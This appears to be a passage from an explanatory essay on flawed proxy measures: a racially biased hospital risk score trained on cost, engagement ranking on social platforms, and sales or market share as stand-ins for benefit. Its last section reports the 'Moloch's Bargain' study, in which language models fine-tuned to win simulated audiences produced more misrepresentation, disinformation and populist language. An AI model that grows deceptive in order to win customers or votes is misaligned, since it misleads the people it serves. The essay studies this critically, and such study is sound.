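| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the algorithm predicts chronic conditions instead of total cost, the patients it selects account for 4.4 percentage points less of the costs and 4.3 points more of the illness. The share of selected patients who are Black nearly doubles.

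Total cost is not the best label even when the goal is to save money. Care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The savings therefore have to come from avoidable costs, and the algorithm trained on avoidable costs finds more of them than the one trained on total cost.

Doctors made many of the final decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 per cent.

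The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. After accounting for scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost and left the rest of the method unchanged. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

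The manufacturer's replication largely addresses the concern about the original patients all coming from a single hospital, but it covers only one company's algorithm. Other developers also rely on cost, so their tools probably have a similar fault, though the audit didn't measure how large it is.

### Testing a label before using it

Social scientists have long had methods for checking whether a number measures what people take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend these methods to computer scientists under the name *measurement modelling*. Developers first name the *construct*, which is what people care about but can't observe directly, such as health need or a teacher's effectiveness. They then write down how the construct relates to something observable and what errors to expect, and test these assumptions before anyone uses the numbers.

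The assumptions about errors matter even for something as simple as height. With an unbiased ruler, the average of many measurements gets close to a person's true height. Heights on dating websites have a different kind of error, because men exaggerate more often than women and by more. Collecting more profiles doesn't remove that difference. If need and cost are both in dollars, the audited algorithm in effect relied on

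cost = need + error

with an average error that is the same for every group. The $1,801 gap is evidence against that assumption.

The tests cover *reliability* and *construct validity*. A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though the teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree, so no single check can establish it.

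Cost passes the simplest test, *face validity*, because it is plausible that sicker people cost more. It does badly on *content validity*, which is how well a measure covers the whole concept and nothing else, because cost reflects access to care as well as health. *Convergent validity* is agreement with other sound measures of the same concept. Agreement with a competitor's score would be weak evidence if the competitor also predicted cost. *Predictive validity* is how well the measure predicts related facts that developers left out of it. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing scores with patients' health, and found that cost failed the test.

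A measure lacks *discriminant validity* if it is picking up some other concept. Jacobs and Wallach think the racial make-up of the selected group was a warning sign, because only 18 per cent were Black despite large racial disparities in health. This seems much weaker evidence than the comparison of health at the same score. About 12 per cent of the sample was Black, so someone who saw only these two figures might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

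The remaining two aspects are whether the measure supports established hypotheses about the concept, and what happens when people use it. The consequences can justify rejecting a measure even if it does well on other tests. The same questions apply to a benchmark that people treat as a measure of an AI system's general ability.

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that a conventional check of construct validity would have cleared cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach reject cost because they test it as a measure of need. That is the right test for a score that hospitals use to find people in need, but a hurried reviewer could have accepted cost because it correlates strongly with illness.

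Adebamowo and colleagues also want reviewers to ask whether the construct is the right target. In care management, this means questioning the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. Someone can be extremely ill and gain little from extra appointments, while a less ill patient might avoid a hospital stay because of them. Even a perfect measure of need would not show which patients benefit most.

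Their paper includes ten prompts for reviewers, such as whether a proxy could reflect access, cost or referral instead of the clinical concept, and whether a negative label could mean that the patient was untested rather than healthy.

The count of chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues used also depends on testing, because a condition generally enters the records only after it is diagnosed. If Black patients have fewer chances to be diagnosed, the true gap in health may be wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions for Black patients against 3.8 for White patients. The count also ignores how severe each condition is, although the laboratory tests partly make up for that.

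Patients can sometimes supply a better label. Adebamowo and colleagues describe work by Pierson and colleagues, who trained a model to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported. The model's severity measure accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than radiologists' standard grades did.

### Finding a bad label with less data

Obermeyer and colleagues needed rich data on nearly 50,000 patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called AEquity that needs far fewer patients. The researchers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them, on samples of increasing size. They use how quickly its errors fall to estimate how many examples it needs to learn the patterns in a group of patients.

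One way to test a label is to compare Black and White patients whom it puts in the same risk category. If one group is much harder to learn, the label has probably grouped together different kinds of patients. A trial of this test on the care management case used 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. The estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but showed no clear difference when it was chronic conditions. Among low-risk patients, some difference remained with every label, but it was smallest when the label was chronic conditions.

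The test is promising as an early warning, but in this case the right answer was already known. The test can only compare labels that someone has thought of, and it doesn't show why a label is bad. Passing also doesn't prove that a label is valid, because a label that picked out equally healthy Black and White patients might pass even though neither group needed the programme.

### Why extra predictors can make things worse

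A hospital that can't replace a biased label can still choose which information the model gets. Developers often include everything available, because they expect useless predictors to do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that including everything can make the model worse when the label has systematic errors.

Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, they are likely to commit fewer crimes in future, but may still be more likely to be arrested. A model that knows the neighbourhood will then raise the score of the less dangerous person.

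The effect on accuracy has a simple form if the model predicts the proxy as well as its inputs allow. Take people who look the same on the basic predictors. Let D be the average variance in their predictions that comes from the extra predictors, and let C be the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. Adding the extra predictors changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

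D − 2C

If the label is perfect or its errors are independent noise, C equals D and the error falls by D. Extra predictors that change the predictions increase the error whenever C is less than half of D. They can therefore make the model worse even when C is positive and they move the predictions in the right direction.

In care management, past spending can play the same role as the neighbourhood, because it helps to predict future spending partly by reflecting access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic information but kept current health. They counted patients as high-need if they had at least three chronic conditions the following year. At every programme size they tested, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more high-need patients and more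 Black patients.

The data were synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. The records imitate statistical patterns in the originals, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size. Developers also can't calculate C without knowing the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring that outcome for a small group of people, which may be affordable even when collecting enough data to train a new model is not.

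### What vendors and regulators did

On 25 October 2019, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sold the algorithm as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", and that the program also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in care.

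The reply about cost was true but didn't answer the regulators' question, which was about need. Meanwhile, Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer had begun working on better labels for a future version. The 84 per cent improvement came from an experiment, so it isn't evidence that hospitals received a corrected product.

Federal rules became stricter in May 2024, when the government published a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) includes a section on discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". According to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, this section covers tools that help determine eligibility for care, whether they are software or paper flowcharts. A score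 that decides who gets extra appointments would plausibly be covered. In October 2025, a federal court struck down some of the rule's provisions in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the others remain in force.

In 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services dropped the *disparate impact* standard under Title VI, the civil rights law that bans racial discrimination by recipients of federal funds (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Under that standard, a practice could count as discrimination because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. The standard suited cases like the cost label, where the algorithm didn't use race.

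The other change concerns what vendors must disclose. From January 2025, federally certified health record software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its intended use, the data it was trained on and how its developers had validated it. A rule the department finalised on 26 October 2026 removes this requirement, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Hospitals that want to know which outcome a risk score predicts will have to ask the vendor.

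## Engagement in place of value to the user on social platforms

Social media companies have disclosed little about what their software predicts, but leaked documents and one voluntary release show that most of it ranks posts by predicted engagement (clicks, replies, shares, time spent). People usually open an app for something else, such as news of their friends or a laugh, and engagement is the proxy for whether they got it.

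In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why companies settled on engagement as a proxy. Their long-term goals, such as revenue and user retention, don't help a program choose one post for one person, because nobody can trace next year's revenue to that choice. Engagement gives feedback on every post within seconds. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on what people watched, rather than on surveys or thumbs-up, because they had vastly more data on watching.

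Engagement is also a proxy for revenue, and probably a better one than it is for value to the user. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 by selling its users' attention to advertisers. A feed that keeps people scrolling through things they later regret can still make money for the company.

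### How a feed is ranked

A large platform has too many posts to score them all, so it first narrows them down to a few hundred candidates. For each one, a trained model estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it or share it, based mainly on how similar users reacted to similar posts. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share)

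The posts with the highest scores go to the top, with some adjustments, for instance to stop one person's posts from filling the feed.

In the invented example below, a user is six times as likely to like a friend's holiday photo as an angry post about a local election, but more likely to reply to the angry post or share it.

| Post | Like | Reply | Share | Score with weights 1, 10, 20 | Score with weights 1, 2, 3 |
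|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Angry post | 5% | 6% | 3% | 1.25 | 0.26 |

The first set of weights puts the angry post on top, and the second puts the photo there. The predictions are identical in both cases, so making them more accurate would not settle which order is better for the user. That depends on how much a reply is worth compared with a like, which somebody has to decide. (Real probabilities are far lower, since on most platforms people engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts.)

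In March 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish the weights in its ranking formula. Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that the weights weren't in the code Twitter released, because engineers change them too often to keep them there. Twitter had already updated the published list once by the time he wrote. The formula gave a high weight to the chance that a user would reject a post, for example by marking it "not interested".

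YouTube ranks videos mainly by how long it expects someone to watch them. Until 2012 it ranked them by how likely someone was to click, which encouraged misleading and sexualised thumbnails. Switching to watch time fixed that particular problem, because viewers who feel tricked usually leave within seconds.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's choice of weights is the best documented. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour contact between people over watching and reading alone (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall.

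Internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained for the *Wall Street Journal* show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new metric, *meaningful social interactions* or MSI, was supposed to reverse the decline. It gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how close the two people were.

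Facebook based the weights partly on experiments. According to a report carried by the television station KEYT, it gave some posts slightly more likes or comments and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore at least partly reflected how well a reaction encouraged more posting. A comment that starts a quarrel can also encourage posting, and the formula had no term for whether anyone found the exchange meaningful.

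Facebook revised the weights several times. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports the changes to the emoji weights, and Narayanan's essay reports the later weight for reshares.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | None reported |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4 later in 2018, then 1.5 in 2020. From September 2020, "angry" counted 0, "love" and "sad" 2 |
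| Reshare | 5 without text, 30 with text | 1.5 in 2020 |
| Significant comment | 30 | Still far above the rest in 2020 |

The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 found that comments were declining more slowly and that more people were using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. However, many of the users Facebook's data scientists surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

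Publishers and politicians had noticed what the formula rewarded. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts, a list of things white people supposedly say, had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but used what worked.

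This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and it is unusual for the people doing the gaming to complain about it. They weren't neutral, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and political parties had reason to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own data, finding that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Facebook replied publicly that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed, which is true but doesn't answer the narrower charge that the formula made posts on Facebook angrier.

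The "angry" emoji is the clearest example of a bad weight. People clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each it contributed little to the total. But the clicks were concentrated on false and toxic posts, which therefore gained a lot. Zuckerberg had told users that they could click "angry" to express dislike, although doing so made Facebook show similar posts more often. After the company set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active.

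Other repairs did reduce engagement. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to push such posts down the feed. The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company released a weaker one. In 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, which the company had already done for posts about health and civic affairs. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the removal more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He had introduced the MSI metric to make time on Facebook more valuable, which was also the purpose of the proposed change.

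Even when Facebook demoted a post, the post could still rank at the top because scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, and halving a billion still leaves 500 million. The heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied in theory are dangerous for the same reason.

Narayanan suspects that the 2020 fix also backfired. Because reshares now counted for little while comments still counted for a lot, posts that provoke arguments may have done even better than before. This is a guess, since the leaked documents mostly end around then.

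### Why people scroll past the point they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that good motives are not enough for a platform to choose a good feed. Their model has a platform that cares only about its users' happiness but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

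In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and scrolls through posts one at a time. Whenever a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves straight on to the next one. The considered side can decide whether to leave only when a post doesn't appeal to the impulsive side. The considered side also decides whether to open the app, and its wishes count in the model as what the user really wants.

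Four numbers describe the situation. Each post gives the considered side an average value of v while it is still interested, and uses time that would otherwise be worth W. After each post there is a probability q that the considered side wants more. There is also a probability p that a post hooks the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its *moreishness*. The considered side wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. The user then keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts, which only waste time. This gives

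session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and if the value would be negative, the user stays away altogether.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. Without moreishness, the user reads ten posts and gains 10 units of value. At p = 0.8, the session grows to 14 posts and the value falls to 6. At p = 10/11, engagement has doubled to 20 posts, but the user gains nothing. If p rises any further, the user quits and engagement drops to zero.

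The platform could also have doubled the session by making its posts interesting for longer. With q = 0.95 and no moreishness, the user again reads 20 posts but gains 20 units instead of none. Someone who looks only at average session length can't tell these two cases apart.

Posts that are hard to put down are often also more enjoyable. If v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, value first climbs from 10 to about 14.7, at a session of around 12 posts, then falls, reaching zero at nearly 30 posts. This is overoptimisation in the sense used earlier. A platform that tracks session length would see its metric keep improving until its users left.

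The considered side isn't always right. A person who resolves to read more foreign news but watches dog videos after work may be making a good decision about the evening. The model assumes only that the two sides sometimes conflict, and there is evidence of this from outside the model. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stop using social media. Those people were no less happy, and some seemed happier.

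In the model, the decision to open the app reveals more about what a user values than the length of a visit does, because the user's deliberate side makes that decision. Facebook seems to have had a similar experience with notifications. Sending more of them raised engagement at first, but a year-long test, which companies rarely run, found the opposite effect.

### Creators who adapt, and users with unusual tastes

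*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) adds the people who write the posts, whom the model of the two sides leaves out. Creators compete for recommendations and can raise engagement either through quality, which takes a lot of effort, or through tricks such as sensational headlines, which take little effort and annoy users. Users refuse anything that annoys them more than it pleases them.

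The model by Immorlica and colleagues predicts that quality and tricks such as clickbait increase together, and they found the same positive relationship in a set of tweets. Users tolerate more clickbait from a post that is otherwise worth reading, so a creator who wants to use more tricks also has to offer more quality. If a platform makes tricks harder to use, creators have less reason to offer the quality that makes users tolerate the tricks, and the average quality of what people read can fall.

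Competition can also cancel out the benefit of good posts, because creators may add tricks until users are barely willing to read. The paper proves that ranking by engagement can then leave users worse off than recommending posts at random from those they would accept. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. A company that cares only about engagement might therefore do better by ranking on something else, although nobody can observe quality as directly as the model's comparison requires.

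Engagement can also be a poor proxy for value to the user when nobody is impulsive and nobody cheats. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) considers a platform that shows two items at a time. Everyone moderately likes the popular items, while niche items delight a few people and bore the rest. A click counts the same whether the user is delighted or mildly interested, so if few enough users love niche items, the platform maximises clicks by showing only popular ones and never learns who would have loved the others.

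Their alternative shows each new user one item of each kind and stops offering niche items if the user doesn't choose them. For a platform that gives a lot of weight to the future, this lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises the average value to users by 53.4 per cent. For one that considers only the present, the loss is 10.6 per cent and the gain is 29.3 per cent.

The 53.4 per cent is an average over very unequal gains. If one user in a hundred likes niche items, the model gives those items a value of 99 for that user, compared with 1 for popular items. Nearly everyone else gains nothing, and how much a real platform would gain depends on whether such enthusiasts exist. In simulations with less extreme assumptions, there were still large gains in value with a tiny loss of engagement. The more useful lesson is probably that a platform can sometimes serve its users better by showing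 them a wider choice, without measuring value.

Engagement ranking can also be very good at finding niche material once it has enough data. Narayanan gives the example of a town too small to support its own food blogger, where TikTok can still find the occasional video about a local restaurant. Before Instagram started ranking its feed in 2016, users missed 70 per cent of the posts in it, presumably including many they would have wanted to see. In the model of the two sides, when a platform can make its posts better but not more moreish, maximising engagement is what users would want.

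### What users say they want

Testing any of this on a real platform requires a measure of value other than engagement. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used ratings from 806 people, recruited in February 2023, who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

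The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection. These comparisons control for the accounts people chose to follow, which many earlier studies did not do.

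For each tweet, the researchers asked whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. If time spent measures value, such a small difference in preference is hard to explain.

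Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Stated preferences are also a proxy for value to the user, and people can sincerely want a feed in which only their opponents are insulted.

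Many tweets had tied ratings, and when the researchers broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without giving people more tweets from their own side. The researchers were choosing from about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find polite posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

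### Changing the feed and watching what happens

Milli and colleagues compared feeds at a single moment. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw and measured how their feelings changed. In the summer of 2024, during the American election campaign, 1,256 X users completed a ten-day experiment with a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for the first three days and then rearranged them.

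A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts for half. The others in each trial kept their normal feeds.

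After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings have taken about three years to change by that much. Short surveys inside the feed also found less anger and sadness among those who saw fewer hostile posts, but the final survey did not find this difference. The effect on warmth is evidence that ranking can change attitudes, though the confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the increase could be tiny.

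Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on engagement when hostile posts were moved down the feed, but their figures don't quite support their conclusion that any effect would be small. People reshared 0.46 per cent of posts instead of 0.74 per cent, a fall of over a third, and liked 4.15 per cent instead of 4.96 per cent. The trial was too small to rule out chance, but a company would want to know whether such a large fall in reshares was real.

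The largest experiments provide evidence against this. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that this had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party, even after three months. A related experiment reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and also found no effect on attitudes.

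Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers changed different things. A chronological feed removes the algorithm's good recommendations along with its bad ones, and it can still show hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues instead removed about 91 per cent of hostile posts from view. They also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, for whom the change would matter most.

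The studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked how each tweet made people feel, and those feelings may fade within minutes. Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes weeks or months later, when friends, television and an election campaign had also influenced them. Facebook also took dozens of special measures around the 2020 election to demote harmful posts, so the normal feed in the comparison may have been milder than usual.

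None of these experiments could measure the effect of changing a whole platform's ranking. If a few thousand people get a different feed, Polish politicians still write their posts for the feed everyone else gets. The accounts people follow also partly reflect years of the algorithm's suggestions, and switching to a chronological feed doesn't undo that. The null results are good evidence that replacing one person's feed for three months has little effect on that person's politics, but much weaker evidence about how politics would have differed if Facebook had chosen different weights in 2018.

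They also do not show whether people got more value from their time. Polarisation is easier to study because political scientists have standard questions for it, while the direct evidence on value to the user comes largely from surveys like the one by Milli and colleagues.

### The addiction trials

American courts have considered the question for children. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, one day after a verdict in a separate New Mexico case, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

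A larger case followed in August, when states took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland. They alleged that the company knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). Meta told the jury that its safety practices were among the best in the industry.

On 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, settling the claims of 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives the terms). The deal came before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A company can settle for many reasons, so the sum is poor evidence of how much harm Meta's feeds did.

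Calling a feed addictive is also a stronger claim than the one Kleinberg and colleagues make. A moreish feed keeps people longer than they would like on a given evening. An addictive substance also changes how much they want it later and how they feel without it. Evidence that teenagers scroll for longer than they intend supports the claim that feeds are moreish, but doesn't establish that they are addictive.

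Critics of these lawsuits object on free speech grounds. They argue that a feed is a selection of other people's words, which companies order as a newspaper editor would. If companies have to pay when scrolling harms someone, they may remove lawful posts that other users value. Plaintiffs answer that they are suing over design, such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos, whatever the posts contain. This argument works well for autoplay but less well for ranking, because changing the ranking weights changes which posts people see.

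In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform that applies its own content standards to a feed as much like an editor, protected by the First Amendment. It expressly left open whether that protection extends to an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. Narayanan describes Facebook's engineers as committed to staying neutral about content and letting the data decide. That neutrality helps when politicians accuse the company of bias, but the less a company has its own view of what people should see, the weaker its claim to be an editor.

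### Addictive design in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their designs create, including risks to users' well-being, so regulators don't have to prove that a particular child was harmed. The platforms must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, both partly over addictive design. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded people with points for activities such as watching videos.

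In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main app also breaks the law, because of its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission suggested phasing out endless scrolling, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommendation system. The first two changes would limit how much the app can increase engagement, but only the third could change what the app is optimised for.

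## Market share, sales and profit in place of benefit

Social media feeds are free, so users' spending doesn't show whether a feed is worth anything to them. Where customers pay, companies often treat sales, profit or market share as a sign that a product benefits people. Standard economics supports this only under certain conditions.

Suppose a phone case costs $8 to make and sells for $9. A customer who would get $12 worth of use from it buys one and is $3 better off, and the seller earns $1. A customer who would get only $5 worth of use doesn't buy one. In general, customers buy a product only when its value to them, v, is higher than the price, and sellers offer it only if the price covers its cost, c. Each sale therefore creates a positive benefit of v − c. Competition keeps the price close to the cost, and a company that wants more customers has to offer a better case or a cheaper one.

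| Condition | How it fails for the phone case |
|---|---|
| Buyers know what they are getting | The seller calls cheap plastic silicone. The buyer pays $9 for a case worth $6 that cost $8 to make, a total loss of $2. |
| Nobody else suffers | The factory's waste does $5 of damage to its neighbours. The $12 case now leaves the world $1 worse off. |
| Sellers compete | A single seller charges $13. The customer who values the case at $12 goes without, and $4 of possible benefit disappears. |
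| The buyer is the user | An employer buys cases in bulk, and staff leave them in a drawer. |
| A dollar means about as much to everyone | The person who would get the most use from the case can't spare $9. |

If a product is worth v to a buyer who overestimates its value by e, the buyer will purchase it whenever v + e is higher than the price. If the product costs c to make and its sale does harm h to other people, the benefit of the sale is only v − c − h. The company can then sell more by increasing e, and earn more by shifting its own costs onto other people, which increases h. The hospital risk scores failed on a different condition, because hospitals bought them but patients were affected by the results.

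Market share is a weaker proxy than sales, since a company can gain it just by taking customers from a rival. Two equally good brands can both advertise heavily and end up with the same customers, who now pay for the advertising.

### Language models trained to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win customers, votes and likes makes them less truthful. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, a model read a real Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the other two tasks, it wrote a campaign speech from a candidate's biography and a post from a news article. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks.

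Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model being trained wrote two versions of each message, and every character commented on both and picked one. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the researchers kept the version that most characters preferred and trained the model to make such messages more likely. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

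El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked all the messages for problems. The table gives the results for text feedback, with gains in percentage points above an even split.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
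| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches also rose, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour increased for both models but remained below 2 per cent.

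The test for disinformation was narrow. GPT-4o flagged any message containing a number that wasn't in the source, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. The test for populism was based on phrases such as "fight for the people", which a populist candidate might reasonably use. When the researchers labelled 100 messages by hand, they mostly agreed with GPT-4o, although it missed some unsafe posts.

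The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3 per cent sales increase, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent, which is within the variation between repeated checks. The simulated customers had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not change and the experiment measured market share.

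Deception probably didn't produce most of the gains. Llama's misleading sales pitches increased by about 0.3 per hundred. Even if every extra one had turned a loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain, unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent, from roughly 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15, while its share of sales hardly changed. The small rise in deception looks more like a side effect of training for persuasion than the cause of the gains, and a company that tracked only its sales would have no reason to look for it.

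### What a simulated audience can show

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation and populist language rose by nearly a fifth on average, but disinformation in campaign speeches didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. How much harm the training does therefore depends partly on the audience the model is trained to win over.

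Real people also compared Llama's sales pitches and preferred the trained model's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices. Simulated customers had preferred it in 55.9 per cent. The match is impressive, but the 925 choices came from only 38 people judging 49 products, and the significance test treats every choice as independent.

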